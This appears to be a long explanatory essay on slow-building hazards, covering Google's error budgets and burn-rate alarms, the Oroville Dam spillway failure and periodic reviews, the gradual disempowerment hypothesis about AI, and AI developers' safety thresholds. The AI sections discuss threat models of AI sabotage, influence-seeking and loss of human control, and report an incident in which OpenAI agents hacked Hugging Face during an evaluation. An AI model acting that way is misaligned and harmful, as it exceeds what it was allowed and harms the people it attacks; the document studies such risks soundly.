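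A fair argument for smaller areas is that a new plant in one corner of a state may not affect the air in another. The rule also prevents a state from drawing an area smaller than the zone that a permitted plant significantly affects. But a state can have smaller areas without resetting the baseline. When EPA divided North Dakota into two areas in 1990, it kept the existing baseline dates and values.

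### Google's error budget

Companies that run large computer services use cumulative budgets to limit failures. Google's engineers set a service level objective, or SLO, which is a target for the share of requests that a service should handle properly. The failures that the target allows are the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses the example of a 99.9 percent target over 30 days, which permits

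30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

of complete failure. The service could equally well fail one request in a thousand all month.

The burn rate measures how fast a service is using its budget:

burn rate = actual error rate ÷ error rate the target allows

The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1, 15 days at a burn rate of 2, and 43 minutes during a total outage, when the burn rate is 1,000.

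It takes some care to turn this into an alarm. Google describes several designs that do not work well:

- An alarm for an error rate of 0.1 percent over ten minutes can go off 144 times a day while the service meets its target.
- An alarm for a burn rate above 36 over one hour never sounds at a burn rate of 35, which exhausts the month's budget in 20.5 hours.
- An alarm that waits until errors have lasted ten minutes restarts its timer whenever the service recovers. If the service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, the alarm stays silent, although each failure uses almost 12 percent of the budget.

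Google's recommended design has four alarms. Each checks the burn rate over a long period and a short one, and sounds only if both rates are too high.

| Burn rate above | Long period | Short period | Budget used over the long period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | call an engineer now |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | call an engineer now |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | next working day |
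| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | next working day |

The fourth column is calculated from the first two. For example, a burn rate of 14.4 for one of the month's 720 hours uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2 percent, of the budget. The long period limits alarms to problems big enough to matter, and the short period limits them to problems that are still going on, so an alarm stops soon after somebody fixes the problem.

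### A burn rate of 1.5

Now suppose a service starts to fail 0.15 percent of its requests instead of the permitted 0.1 percent. Its burn rate is 1.5, and its budget will be gone in

30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 days.

With 10,000 requests an hour, the service would have 15 failures where the target allows ten. If failures occur independently, an hourly count that averages ten has a standard deviation of about three, so 15 failures in a single hour would not be unusual. They would use 0.2 percent of the monthly budget, about a tenth of the amount that triggers a call to an engineer.

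Only the slowest of Google's four alarms detects this. If the service had no errors beforehand, its average burn rate over three days reaches 1 after two days, and the alarm sounds soon afterwards. By then the service has used 10 percent of its budget, and the rest will last another 18 days, which gives an engineer plenty of time to deal with the problem during working hours.

### What a budget and a rate limit catch

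A rate limit restricts how fast harm may occur or a budget may be used. Write h(t) for the harm done at step t. The rate limit sounds an alarm when

h(t) ≥ r

and the cumulative budget when

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(t) ≥ B.

If harm continues just below the rate limit r, it uses up the budget B after about B/r steps. The rate limit therefore determines how quickly the budget can be used up without warning, while the budget limits the total damage a slow hazard can do.

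A leak of 0.9 litres a minute would never break a limit of one litre a minute, but it would use up an annual budget of 10,000 litres in less than eight days. The plant needs the per-minute limit as well as the budget, because a burst pipe that released 1,000 litres a minute would use up all 10,000 litres in ten minutes, too fast for the budget to help.

With a target of 99.999 percent, a total outage exhausts the monthly budget in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems could alert anyone. Google advises making a sudden total failure very unlikely, for instance by releasing each software change to 1 percent of users first. A faulty change then takes 43 minutes to exhaust the budget. Because this method limits the rate of the change itself, it works even before anyone notices a fault.

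Unlike CUSUM, a budget makes no allowance for normal variation, so ordinary harm can use it up even when nothing has changed. This makes it a poor detector of small changes but a good safeguard when people care about the total.

### When the budget starts again

A service with a steady burn rate of 0.9 uses nine tenths of its error budget every month and never sets off an alarm. Its error rate could have risen tenfold over several years to reach that level. This may not matter for failed web requests, since last year's failures do not usually make this year's worse.

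It matters a great deal when losses last. Suppose a law allows a country to clear 2 percent of its forest each year, measured from what is standing every January. After 50 years of perfect compliance, the remaining share is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

and nearly two thirds of the forest is gone. Each new budget treats the previous losses as normal, like the stock exchanges' daily baseline. A budget of 2 percent of the original forest, with no renewal, would have stopped the clearing after one year.

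A budget that never resets is harder to maintain, because once a clean-air increment is used up, every new plant depends on someone else cutting pollution, and the pressure to redraw the baseline grows. Whether a budget should be renewed depends on how much the harm heals in the meantime. If it heals only partly, a short-term budget could be combined with a permanent limit on the total.

If a 43-minute budget reset at midnight on the first of each month, a service could fail for 43 minutes before midnight and another 43 afterwards without exceeding either month's budget. Measuring downtime over a rolling 30-day period prevents this.

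People can enlarge a budget too. Lowering Google's target from 99.9 to 99 percent raises the monthly allowance from 43 minutes to 432. Google considers this reasonable if users would be just as happy, but notes that it is a product decision that engineers have to negotiate with others. A company can at least check users' satisfaction before it relaxes the limit.

### Who gets the budget, and what goes into it

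A shared budget raises the question of who may use it. Stensvaag imagines two companies that own oil shale in the Rocky Mountains. The first to get a permit may leave too little of the increment for its competitor, and it might welcome a baseline set too low, because that would leave less room for anyone else. A company may then be unable to build a newer, cleaner plant while an older, dirtier one keeps running. People may also come to see the budget as an amount they should use, as the Dutch government and its partners did with Groningen's production caps.

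Those who cannot get a larger share of the budget may ask for an exemption. The federal rule lets states leave out of the count particles from construction and other temporary activities, as well as some pollution from new sources outside the United States. Local plants can hardly be held responsible for foreign smoke, but people still breathe the uncounted particles, and the air can become dirtier than the budget allows.

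Finally, a budget works only if people can measure the harm and add it up, which is hard with fine particles. Some form in the air from sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, so a ton of emissions does not raise the concentration by a fixed amount. And when two plants affect the same place on different days, their highest combined contribution is not the sum of their separate daily highs.

Failed requests are easier to count, but they are not equally bad. A 43-minute outage and a month of scattered failures can use the same amount of the error budget, though customers may find one much worse than the other. Limits on AI's share of decisions would have a similar problem, because some decisions matter far more than others.

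Error budgets are also hard to apply to services with few requests. A service that receives ten requests an hour can fail only seven in 30 days under a 99.9 percent target, and each failure uses almost 14 percent of the budget. Google suggests combining several small, related services so that a single failure does not alert an engineer. But one of them could then fail completely without using enough of the shared budget to trigger the faster alarms.

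## The Oroville Dam and what scheduled reviews can miss

Charts and budgets work only for things that somebody measures. Periodic reassessment can cover more, because it doesn't depend on an alarm and reviewers can examine parts of a system that nobody measures. But independent consultants reviewed California's Oroville Dam nine times between 1973 and 2014, and its main spillway still broke up in February 2017 because of weaknesses whose signs inspectors had first recorded in 1969.

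Oroville Dam, at 770 feet, is the tallest in the United States. The California Department of Water Resources finished it in 1968 and owns it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric projects, regulates the dam along with a state dam-safety division that is part of the department itself. The main spillway is a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long that carries surplus water to the Feather River. The emergency spillway beside it is a concrete weir that lets water run down a natural hillside.

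On the morning of February 7, 2017, operators were increasing the flow in the chute when two workers nearby heard a loud bang. Part of the concrete slab had lifted, and the water was eroding a large hole in the weak rock underneath. The department closed the gates, then reopened them but limited the flow, partly to keep the power plant from flooding. The lake rose, and on February 11 it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The flow peaked at less than 4 percent of that spillway's stated capacity, but it cut into the hillside so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

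A limit on the flow in the chute would not have prevented this. The slab failed at about 52,500 cubic feet per second, although the chute had carried more than 70,000 in 2006 and about 160,000 in 1997.

### Flaws in the slab and the rock

The Independent Forensic Team (2018), six specialists whom FERC required the department to hire, traced the failure to the original design and construction. The design called for a slab at least 15 inches thick, but the groundwater drains below it stuck up into the concrete, leaving as little as 7 inches above them. The team looked at 110 other chutes from the same period. Only about 8 percent had drains that protruded into the slab, and none of those drains took up as large a share of its thickness.

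The concrete cracked above the pipes within a month of pouring. From then on, water rushing down the chute could enter the cracks and joints and push the slab up from below. The consultants who reviewed the dam in 1973 recorded that the slab's weight would hold it down until water reached the top of the drainpipes, and that steel anchors could resist the pressure of another 5 feet of water.

Fast water can exert much more pressure than that. If a raised edge stops water moving at speed v, the resulting pressure equals that of a column of water with height

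v²/2g

where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. At 50 feet per second, a speed chosen only for illustration, this gives

50² ÷ 64.4 ≈ 39 feet

Only part of this pressure would get under a slab, and working drains would relieve some of it, but 5 feet was still a small margin.

The rock was also worse than the designer had assumed. The specifications required rock that was at most moderately weathered. During construction the department relaxed this to require that only 50 percent of the rock meet that standard, but did not define the area over which to measure the percentage. Where the chute later failed, the slab lay on rock that had partly weathered to a soil-like material. The anchors reached only 5 feet into this rock, and apparently nobody adjusted them.

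The chute had these flaws from the beginning, so they cannot explain why it failed in 2017 and not in 1997. The Independent Forensic Team thought several slow changes had probably combined, such as crumbling repairs, rusting steel, weaker anchors and shallow gaps where water had washed out the material under the slab. The flood destroyed the evidence where the failure began, so the exact combination is unknown. The Oroville failure therefore involved both drift and an old defect that nobody had recognized.

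### How the drain flows became normal

When the department first used the spillway, in January 1969, state inspectors saw surprisingly large amounts of water coming out of the drains. They called the flows "mystifying but probably not dangerous as the chute is anchored" and suggested asking the designers. The Independent Forensic Team found no record that anyone asked them.

That March, the department's engineers compared the drainage at different flows in the chute. Drainage at 7,000 cubic feet per second was 70 percent of what it was at 17,000, and with the gates closed but leaking it was 30 percent. The engineers correctly concluded that most of the water in the drains came from the chute, but they did not discuss what this meant for a system built to collect groundwater.

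By 1973 a state inspector described all conditions in the chute as normal. In 1976, state inspectors warned that water entering the drains could eventually overload them and lift the slab. They saw no sign of this happening and asked for repairs to the damaged concrete. There is no record that anyone compared their warning with the 5-foot allowance in the 1973 review. One of the inspectors had also been there in 1969, so the loss of experienced staff explains little. The forensic team called this pattern normalization of deviance, the process Vaughan had described at NASA.

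In 2003 a trainee engineer at the department tried to find out whether the flows were normal. In the emails that followed, someone wrote that "there don't seem to be any historical records on the subject" and that the quantity was normal as far as they could recall. But records existed from 1969. Staff began estimating the flows again, though only with the gates closed, and the results were erratic. Within one week, at almost the same lake level, four outlets went from dry to flowing while another went from as much as 100 gallons a minute to dry. An alarm based on these readings would have been hard to interpret. As far as the forensic team could establish, nobody measured the drains while the spillway was in use between 1969 and the failure.

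### Nine reviews and one conclusion

FERC required independent consultants to review the dam about every five years. In the first review in 1973, they judged the spillways "competently designed and constructed". Some of the people who briefed them had worked on the original construction. One of those consultants wrote the second review in 1979, which covered findings and events since the first.

Later reviewers also tended to focus on changes in the previous five years, and the Independent Forensic Team found that they had copied some descriptions from one report to the next. Every report concluded the project was suitable for continued operation, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *FERC Inspection Reports*.

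A review used this way works much like a deviation alarm with a moving baseline. The cracks and drain flows were already present at the first review, so a comparison with the previous report showed nothing new.

It also wastes most of the benefit of repeating the review. Suppose each review has a 20 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If reviewers work independently, the chance that all nine miss it is

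0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

or about one in seven. If the last eight simply accept the conclusion of the first, the chance is 80 percent.

The 2014 review came closest to finding the danger. The reviewers listed ways the dam could fail and identified essentially the same failure that began in the chute three years later, but they ruled it out, mainly because they believed the rock would not erode. They also reasoned that a broken chute would not lead to an uncontrolled release of the lake. The forensic team thought this second judgment might have been correct, but a broken chute could still limit the operators' control of the lake, which is how the emergency began. The reviewers also thought the slab was in good condition. They may have mistaken repairs from 2013 for repairs from 2009 that had lasted well.

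A careful reading of the files would have disproved the belief about the rock. Geologists had described deep, irregular weathering in 1962, but the final geology report left out their detailed drilling logs and opened with a description of fresh, hard rock. In the 2000s, outside groups questioned the safety of the emergency spillway, and FERC asked the department to investigate. A 2005 department memo concluded that the bedrock would not erode, although the attached drilling logs showed fairly deep weathering at the weir. A 2009 study assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of material on the hillside could wash away, even though one of its tables listed soil and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep.

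Another series of department reports copied a correct description of the rock, including its substantial weathering, from one report to the next until 2006. Apparently nobody reconciled this description with the incorrect one.

### Would a deeper review have helped?

The Independent Forensic Team thought that more frequent inspections probably would not have prevented the failure. Inspectors often looked at the chute from the gate structure, where they could see only its flatter upper part, but a closer look would mainly have shown them cracks and damaged concrete that they already knew about. The team recommended periodic reviews that cover a structure's whole history, from design and construction to repairs, and compare it with current practice. It believed that reviewers doing this at Oroville would likely have connected the facts.

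That is easier to say after the failure, as the team acknowledged. In 1997 the chute had survived a flow three times as large as the one that broke it, and a reviewer could reasonably have found this reassuring. Some evidence does not depend on hindsight, though. During the emergency, the department's own engineers and geologists went back to the geological records and argued strongly against letting water over the emergency spillway, so the files contained enough information to reach the right conclusion within days. But a huge hole in supposedly solid rock had made these specialists suspicious, and a routine reviewer might not have read the same files as critically.

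### Deeper reviews at ten-year intervals

After Oroville, a panel examined FERC's annual inspections and five-yearly reviews and suggested improvements (FERC, 2018). The commission proposed new rules in July 2020, two months after the Edenville and Sanford dams failed in Michigan. It issued the final rule in December 2021 and published it the following month as *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (FERC, 2022).

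Independent consultants still inspect each dam every five years, but they now alternate between a periodic inspection and a comprehensive assessment. According to FERC, the comprehensive assessment includes a detailed review of the design, engineering analyses and construction history, an evaluation of the spillways, and a risk analysis. Each kind takes place every ten years, according to the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report. On this schedule, Oroville would have had about four comprehensive assessments before 2017.

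The dam's owner began reassessing the whole Oroville complex in January 2018, without waiting for the rule. An independent board reviewed the work, and the results appeared in November 2020, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Dam Safety Comprehensive Needs Assessment*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a similar approach for nuclear plants in its safety guide SSG-25, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Reviewers consider all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. According to a draft revision of the guide, they assess the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications and compare the plant with current safety standards (IAEA, 2025). Assessing cumulative effects can reveal drift that separate reviews of each modification would miss.

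Oroville shows why reviewers need to compare a dam with both its original design and current standards. Checking the chute against its specifications would have revealed the weak rock, and checking the drains against their purpose would have raised questions about the large flows. But the designer had drawn the drainpipes protruding into the slab, so a reviewer would have had to compare the drawings with better practice elsewhere to see this as a flaw.

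This kind of comparison can be expensive. Old plants and dams rarely meet every modern standard, and replacing everything that falls short would be impractical. The forensic team therefore suggested asking whether each difference from current practice creates a risk of failure and, if there is too little information to decide, whether the risk justifies further study. The IAEA's guide describes what a good review should involve, but it can't show how often such reviews lead operators to make major improvements or close a plant.

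### What makes a review effective

The Oroville consultants came from outside the department, but they were not independent in practice. In 2014, the department's opinion of the rock heavily influenced the conclusion. Even honest reviewers can repeat an old mistake if they take the basic facts from the owner or the previous report. One remedy would be to have them write down their own conclusions from the original documents before reading the last review. This would duplicate some work, but a second review is valuable because of that duplication.

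Reviewers also need usable records and the expertise to interpret them. The department had scattered its documents across several divisions, and the main technical file for the 2014 review lacked drawings of the slab details. The review report included such drawings, but the Independent Forensic Team found no evidence that anyone had studied them. The team thought it likely that no real expert on spillways had played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the Oroville spillway before 2017.

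Someone must also be able to require action. Staff at both regulators said they had sometimes struggled to get the department to comply, and the forensic team noted that regulators can impose only limited sanctions in practice. But stronger powers would have made little difference at Oroville, because no reviewer had asked for the chute to be rebuilt. Reviews did lead to smaller repairs. In 1997, following comments from a state-mandated review board in 1994, the department arranged for damaged parts of the slab to be patched. Such patches repaired the visible damage but did not address its causes.

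The right interval depends on how fast the hazard develops. Suppose a hazard becomes detectable T years before it is irreversible, and that fixing it takes R years. Reviews are certain to come in time only if the interval I satisfies

I ≤ T − R

If a hazard takes 12 years to become irreversible and three years to fix, a review has to take place within the first nine. If reviews happen every ten years and the hazard could begin at any time, there is a 90 percent chance that a review will fall within those nine years, and the reviewers still have to notice the problem.

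At Oroville, reviews were frequent enough, since reviewers had more than 40 years to act on the first signs. At Davis-Besse, acid could in principle have eaten through the reactor head in about 20 months. A review held every ten years would have had at most a one-in-six chance of coming early enough to prevent this, even if the repair had been instantaneous. The IAEA accordingly treats periodic reviews as an addition to routine ones.

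## Whether gradual loss of human influence over AI-run systems is a drift hazard

After the accidents and near misses described so far, people could still investigate what had happened and change the rules. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns the loss of that ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any AI system seizing power. Nobody has observed the whole process, so the hypothesis rests mainly on an argument about incentives. Comparing it with past cases can help show whether ordinary alarms would miss such a process, though it can't show that the process will happen.

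### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions because institutions need them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence matters more. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, and for over a century roughly 60 percent of the country's output has gone to pay for labor. A company therefore has to sell things people want and hire people willing to work for it.

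States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks being overthrown, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Jan Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit says that oil states tend to be authoritarian, and that states whose economies and armies run on AI could become authoritarian too.

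Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with those communities. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems created, selected and passed on much of a society's culture.

AI could remove the need for people in all three areas. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might eventually do almost any cognitive task, including those that displaced workers would move to. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who wants to keep the staff but has to dismiss them once a competitor brings in cheaper robots. Companies also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, which makes automating it more necessary.

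Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes people losing political and social influence as they lose economic leverage. Even a remedy can do harm. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because protecting people's economic interests would then depend on the government remaining responsive to them.

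They distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In relative disempowerment, they may live well but control less and less of what happens. For example, suppose that people direct all spending today, that the spending they direct grows by 2 percent a year, and that the whole economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years they would spend 81 percent more than before, but their share of all spending would be

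(1.02 ÷ 1.10)³⁰ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent.

### Erosion with and without a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a related danger with a different ending. Under the accumulative risk hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In a scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation and surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and governments can't coordinate a response.

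The hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues does not require such an event, since people's influence can shrink while everything keeps working. The two dangers therefore need different monitoring. A society growing more fragile might take longer to recover from each small outage, and that recovery time could be measured. But if a society relies more and more on competent AI, it might have fewer outages, so its outage record would look reassuring even as people lost influence.

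*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event, but illustrates it with a scenario from Kulveit and colleagues in which people lose their jobs until they can't afford basic needs.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated parts of both accounts in *What failure looks like* (2019). Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". Christiano also thought that training could produce patterns of behavior that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

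### Five features of the earlier cases

The historical cases suggest five things to look for: each step seems reasonable on its own, no step crosses a limit, the change is slow relative to the monitor, the feedback that would correct it weakens, and recovery is hard after a certain point.

Each step could seem reasonable. A manager who lets AI choose suppliers, or an official who uses it to draft a regulation, may have better reasons than Alaska Airlines had for greasing its jackscrews less often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values even while people still hold every job. But some steps would be deliberate abuses rather than drift. If a government automated its police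 so that officers couldn't refuse to suppress a protest, its opponents would have a clear decision to fight.

Few steps would cross a limit, mainly because few limits exist on how much people may delegate. AI developers' capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not how many decisions people have handed to it. Allowing an AI system to own property or sit as a judge would still be conspicuous, because it would usually require a change in the law, which opponents could contest. But an elected minister can follow AI advice every time without any legal change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared.

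Whether the change is too slow for monitoring to catch depends on what people monitor. If labor's share of output fell by one point a year, any single year's fall might pass for ordinary variation. After ten years, the share would have fallen to 50 percent, after more than a century at about 60 percent, and economists would notice. Wages are a less reliable warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. An alarm for falling wages would not go off during the years when people had the most power to respond. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a whole institution serves people.

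Weakened feedback is the most important of the five, because the hypothesis is largely about it. The Groningen gas field is a small and mixed precedent. The Dutch state earned a lot from the gas, and ministers neglected the residents' safety, much as one would expect from the comparison with rentier states. But the country remained a democracy, and its courts forced cuts in production. The state also still needed its citizens' work and taxes, so the case is only weak evidence of what would happen if it didn't.

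People can also lose the skills needed to correct an AI system. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practicing a skill become dependent on the system and may be unable to fix it when it fails. AI could also strengthen feedback. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting tools to help people see where events are heading, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

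The evidence is weakest for a point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Low influence at one time does not show that people cannot realistically regain it. Oppressive governments have fallen before, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that those governments relied on people to work and fight. A state with automated police might be able to predict and stop any uprising. The reply is plausible, but it can't be tested against history because no state has ever been able to do without people.

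### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of the earlier cases, something dramatic finally drew attention, such as an explosion, a hole in a reactor head or an earthquake that sent people running from their homes. Relative disempowerment might never produce anything like this. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to come with economic growth, less crime and more efficient public services. These would be real improvements, but they wouldn't show that people still had influence, just as a safe shuttle flight didn't show that the O-rings were sound.

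The people who would have to respond also differ. The Rogers Commission, the NTSB and the Dutch courts had powers that the drift they examined had not removed. With gradual disempowerment, the voters and officials who receive the warning are among the people losing influence, so a late response would be harder than an early one. For example, suppose the loss becomes irreversible after 20 years. If a remedy always takes three years, people can wait until year 17 to begin. If it takes three years now and one more for every year they wait, a remedy begun in year t finishes in time only if

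t + (3 + t) ≤ 20

so they must begin by the middle of year 9.

Choosing a baseline is harder too. For Flight 261, anyone could look up Douglas's specified greasing interval. No similar document specifies how much influence people should have, or which people should have it. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly do not claim that today's institutions are ethical or just, and someone with little influence today may not want the present distribution to be the standard.

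People also disagree about what they would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three possibilities that the philosopher Adam Bales set out in 2024. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get things worth having. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A prosperous population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, and a monitor that tracked only living standards would miss it.

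Delegating decisions to AI has benefits, whereas O-ring damage had none. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that people may regard the hazard itself, AI with general capabilities, as a good thing. Groningen's gas was also valuable, which helps explain why the government took so long to stop extracting it. People already leave many decisions to doctors, pilots and elected representatives, and generally don't consider themselves disempowered if they can replace them. A rising share of decisions made by AI is therefore weak evidence of harm unless people are also losing the ability to take those decisions back.

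Finally, AI may change society too fast for the term "creeping crisis", which Boin and colleagues reserve for threats that develop over a long time. If AI replaced most workers within five years, the unemployment would be obvious. Legislators might still respond too slowly, but the threat would not have gone unnoticed. "Gradual" in the hypothesis mainly means that there is no sudden takeover, and CBS News reports that experts do not take the word to mean the problem is far off.

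### Resistance and other negative feedback

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out negative feedback, which would slow or reverse it.

Jedlička points to past revolts against machinery. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and a 2023 campaign by the Writers Guild of America for rules on AI in film and television. AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organize. People also often try to recover a freedom when they feel someone is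 taking it away, which is another reason to expect resistance.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese government controls AI tightly, and the United States regulates it lightly. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change the AI that companies build. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

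Jedlička goes too far in saying that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, discusses a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage, and describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that countries that held back might fall behind those that did not. A fairer version of Jedlička's criticism is that neither scenario explains when resistance would succeed.

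A small invented model shows why this matters. Let L be the percentage of their influence that people have lost. Each year, outside pressure takes away p more points, reinforcement adds a fraction a of the existing loss, and resistance wins back a fraction c:

yearly change in L = p + aL − cL

With p = 1, a = 0.05 and c = 0.15, the loss levels off at 10 points. With a = 0.15 and c = 0.05 instead, it keeps accelerating and reaches 57 points after 20 years. But after three years the losses are 2.7 and 3.3 points, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements which path society was on.

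Kulveit and colleagues would presumably object that c does not stay constant, because people need influence in order to resist. Suppose a is 0.05 again, and resistance starts at 0.15 but weakens in proportion to the influence lost, so that c = 0.15 × (1 − L/100). Then

yearly change in L = 1 − 0.1L + 0.0015L²

The loss now levels off at about 12 points. But if a war or another shock pushed it above about 54, it would grow until people had no influence left. Doubling the outside pressure to 2 points a year would also keep it from leveling off. Its growth would slow to a third of a point a year when people had lost about a third of their influence, which might look like success, but would then speed up again. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows how resistance could work well for years and still fail later.

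Events in 2026 support Jedlička up to a point and show that it is clearly wrong to assume a passive public. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes society's reaction to this and similar incidents as "fierce", even though the harm was relatively small. Warnings about existential risk reached more of the public, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

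But people were reacting to a break-in with an identifiable victim and culprit. Like the Huizinge earthquake, it drew attention to a danger that had been growing for some time. The Writers Guild's campaign is better evidence of whether people would oppose a long series of useful AI products that break no rules, because the writers were resisting gradual replacement itself.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and he warns that past escapes from technological dangers don't guarantee another. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would come early enough or achieve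 what the protesters wanted.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that AI will displace people from control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Even if researchers invent a method quickly, companies need time to build products from it, and other organizations need time to adopt them. In a presentation of the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. He and Kapoor expect people and organizations to remain in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

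A slower pace would give institutions more time to adapt, but time alone may not be enough, as decades of reviews at Oroville showed. Slow change also gives people more time to get used to each new level of delegation.

The bigger disagreement is over whether human control would be effective. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. Narayanan may also expect people to delegate a lot to AI. According to a reader's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he described a future in which AI takes over most of a chief executive's decisions. If the account is accurate, his view depends heavily on how well people control those decisions. The O-ring waivers show that a person can have the authority to stop something and still approve it every time.

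Narayanan and Kapoor take slow social harm seriously. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they consider systemic risks the most pressing, including inequality, concentration of power and the erosion of democracy. These overlap with the harms Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and recommend making society more resilient instead of taking drastic measures against a superintelligence.

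Kapoor and Narayanan's forecasts have had mixed success. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence has disproved, or will soon disprove, some of their predictions about AI's ability to forecast events and persuade people. Better persuasion could increase AI's influence over culture. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

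They also argued that the year's incidents supported their continuity hypothesis, since the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This is reasonable evidence that early failures can give warning of worse ones, including a cyberattack like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because AI systems could do what their owners asked and leave no incident to investigate.

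## Safety thresholds at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI test their AI models for dangerous capabilities and have published the thresholds at which they will strengthen their safeguards. In 2026 an OpenAI model crossed one of these thresholds, and Anthropic's models came close to another and may have crossed it. Both companies also delayed some of their work.

### What the thresholds measure

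Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
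| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

Anthropic judges whether a threshold has been crossed by weighing test results and other evidence rather than by a fixed test score, because it can't yet specify in detail which tests would settle the question. For each threshold, it lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. At the automated research threshold, for instance, it plans to log and analyze all its critical development work. It recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that users, employees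 and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

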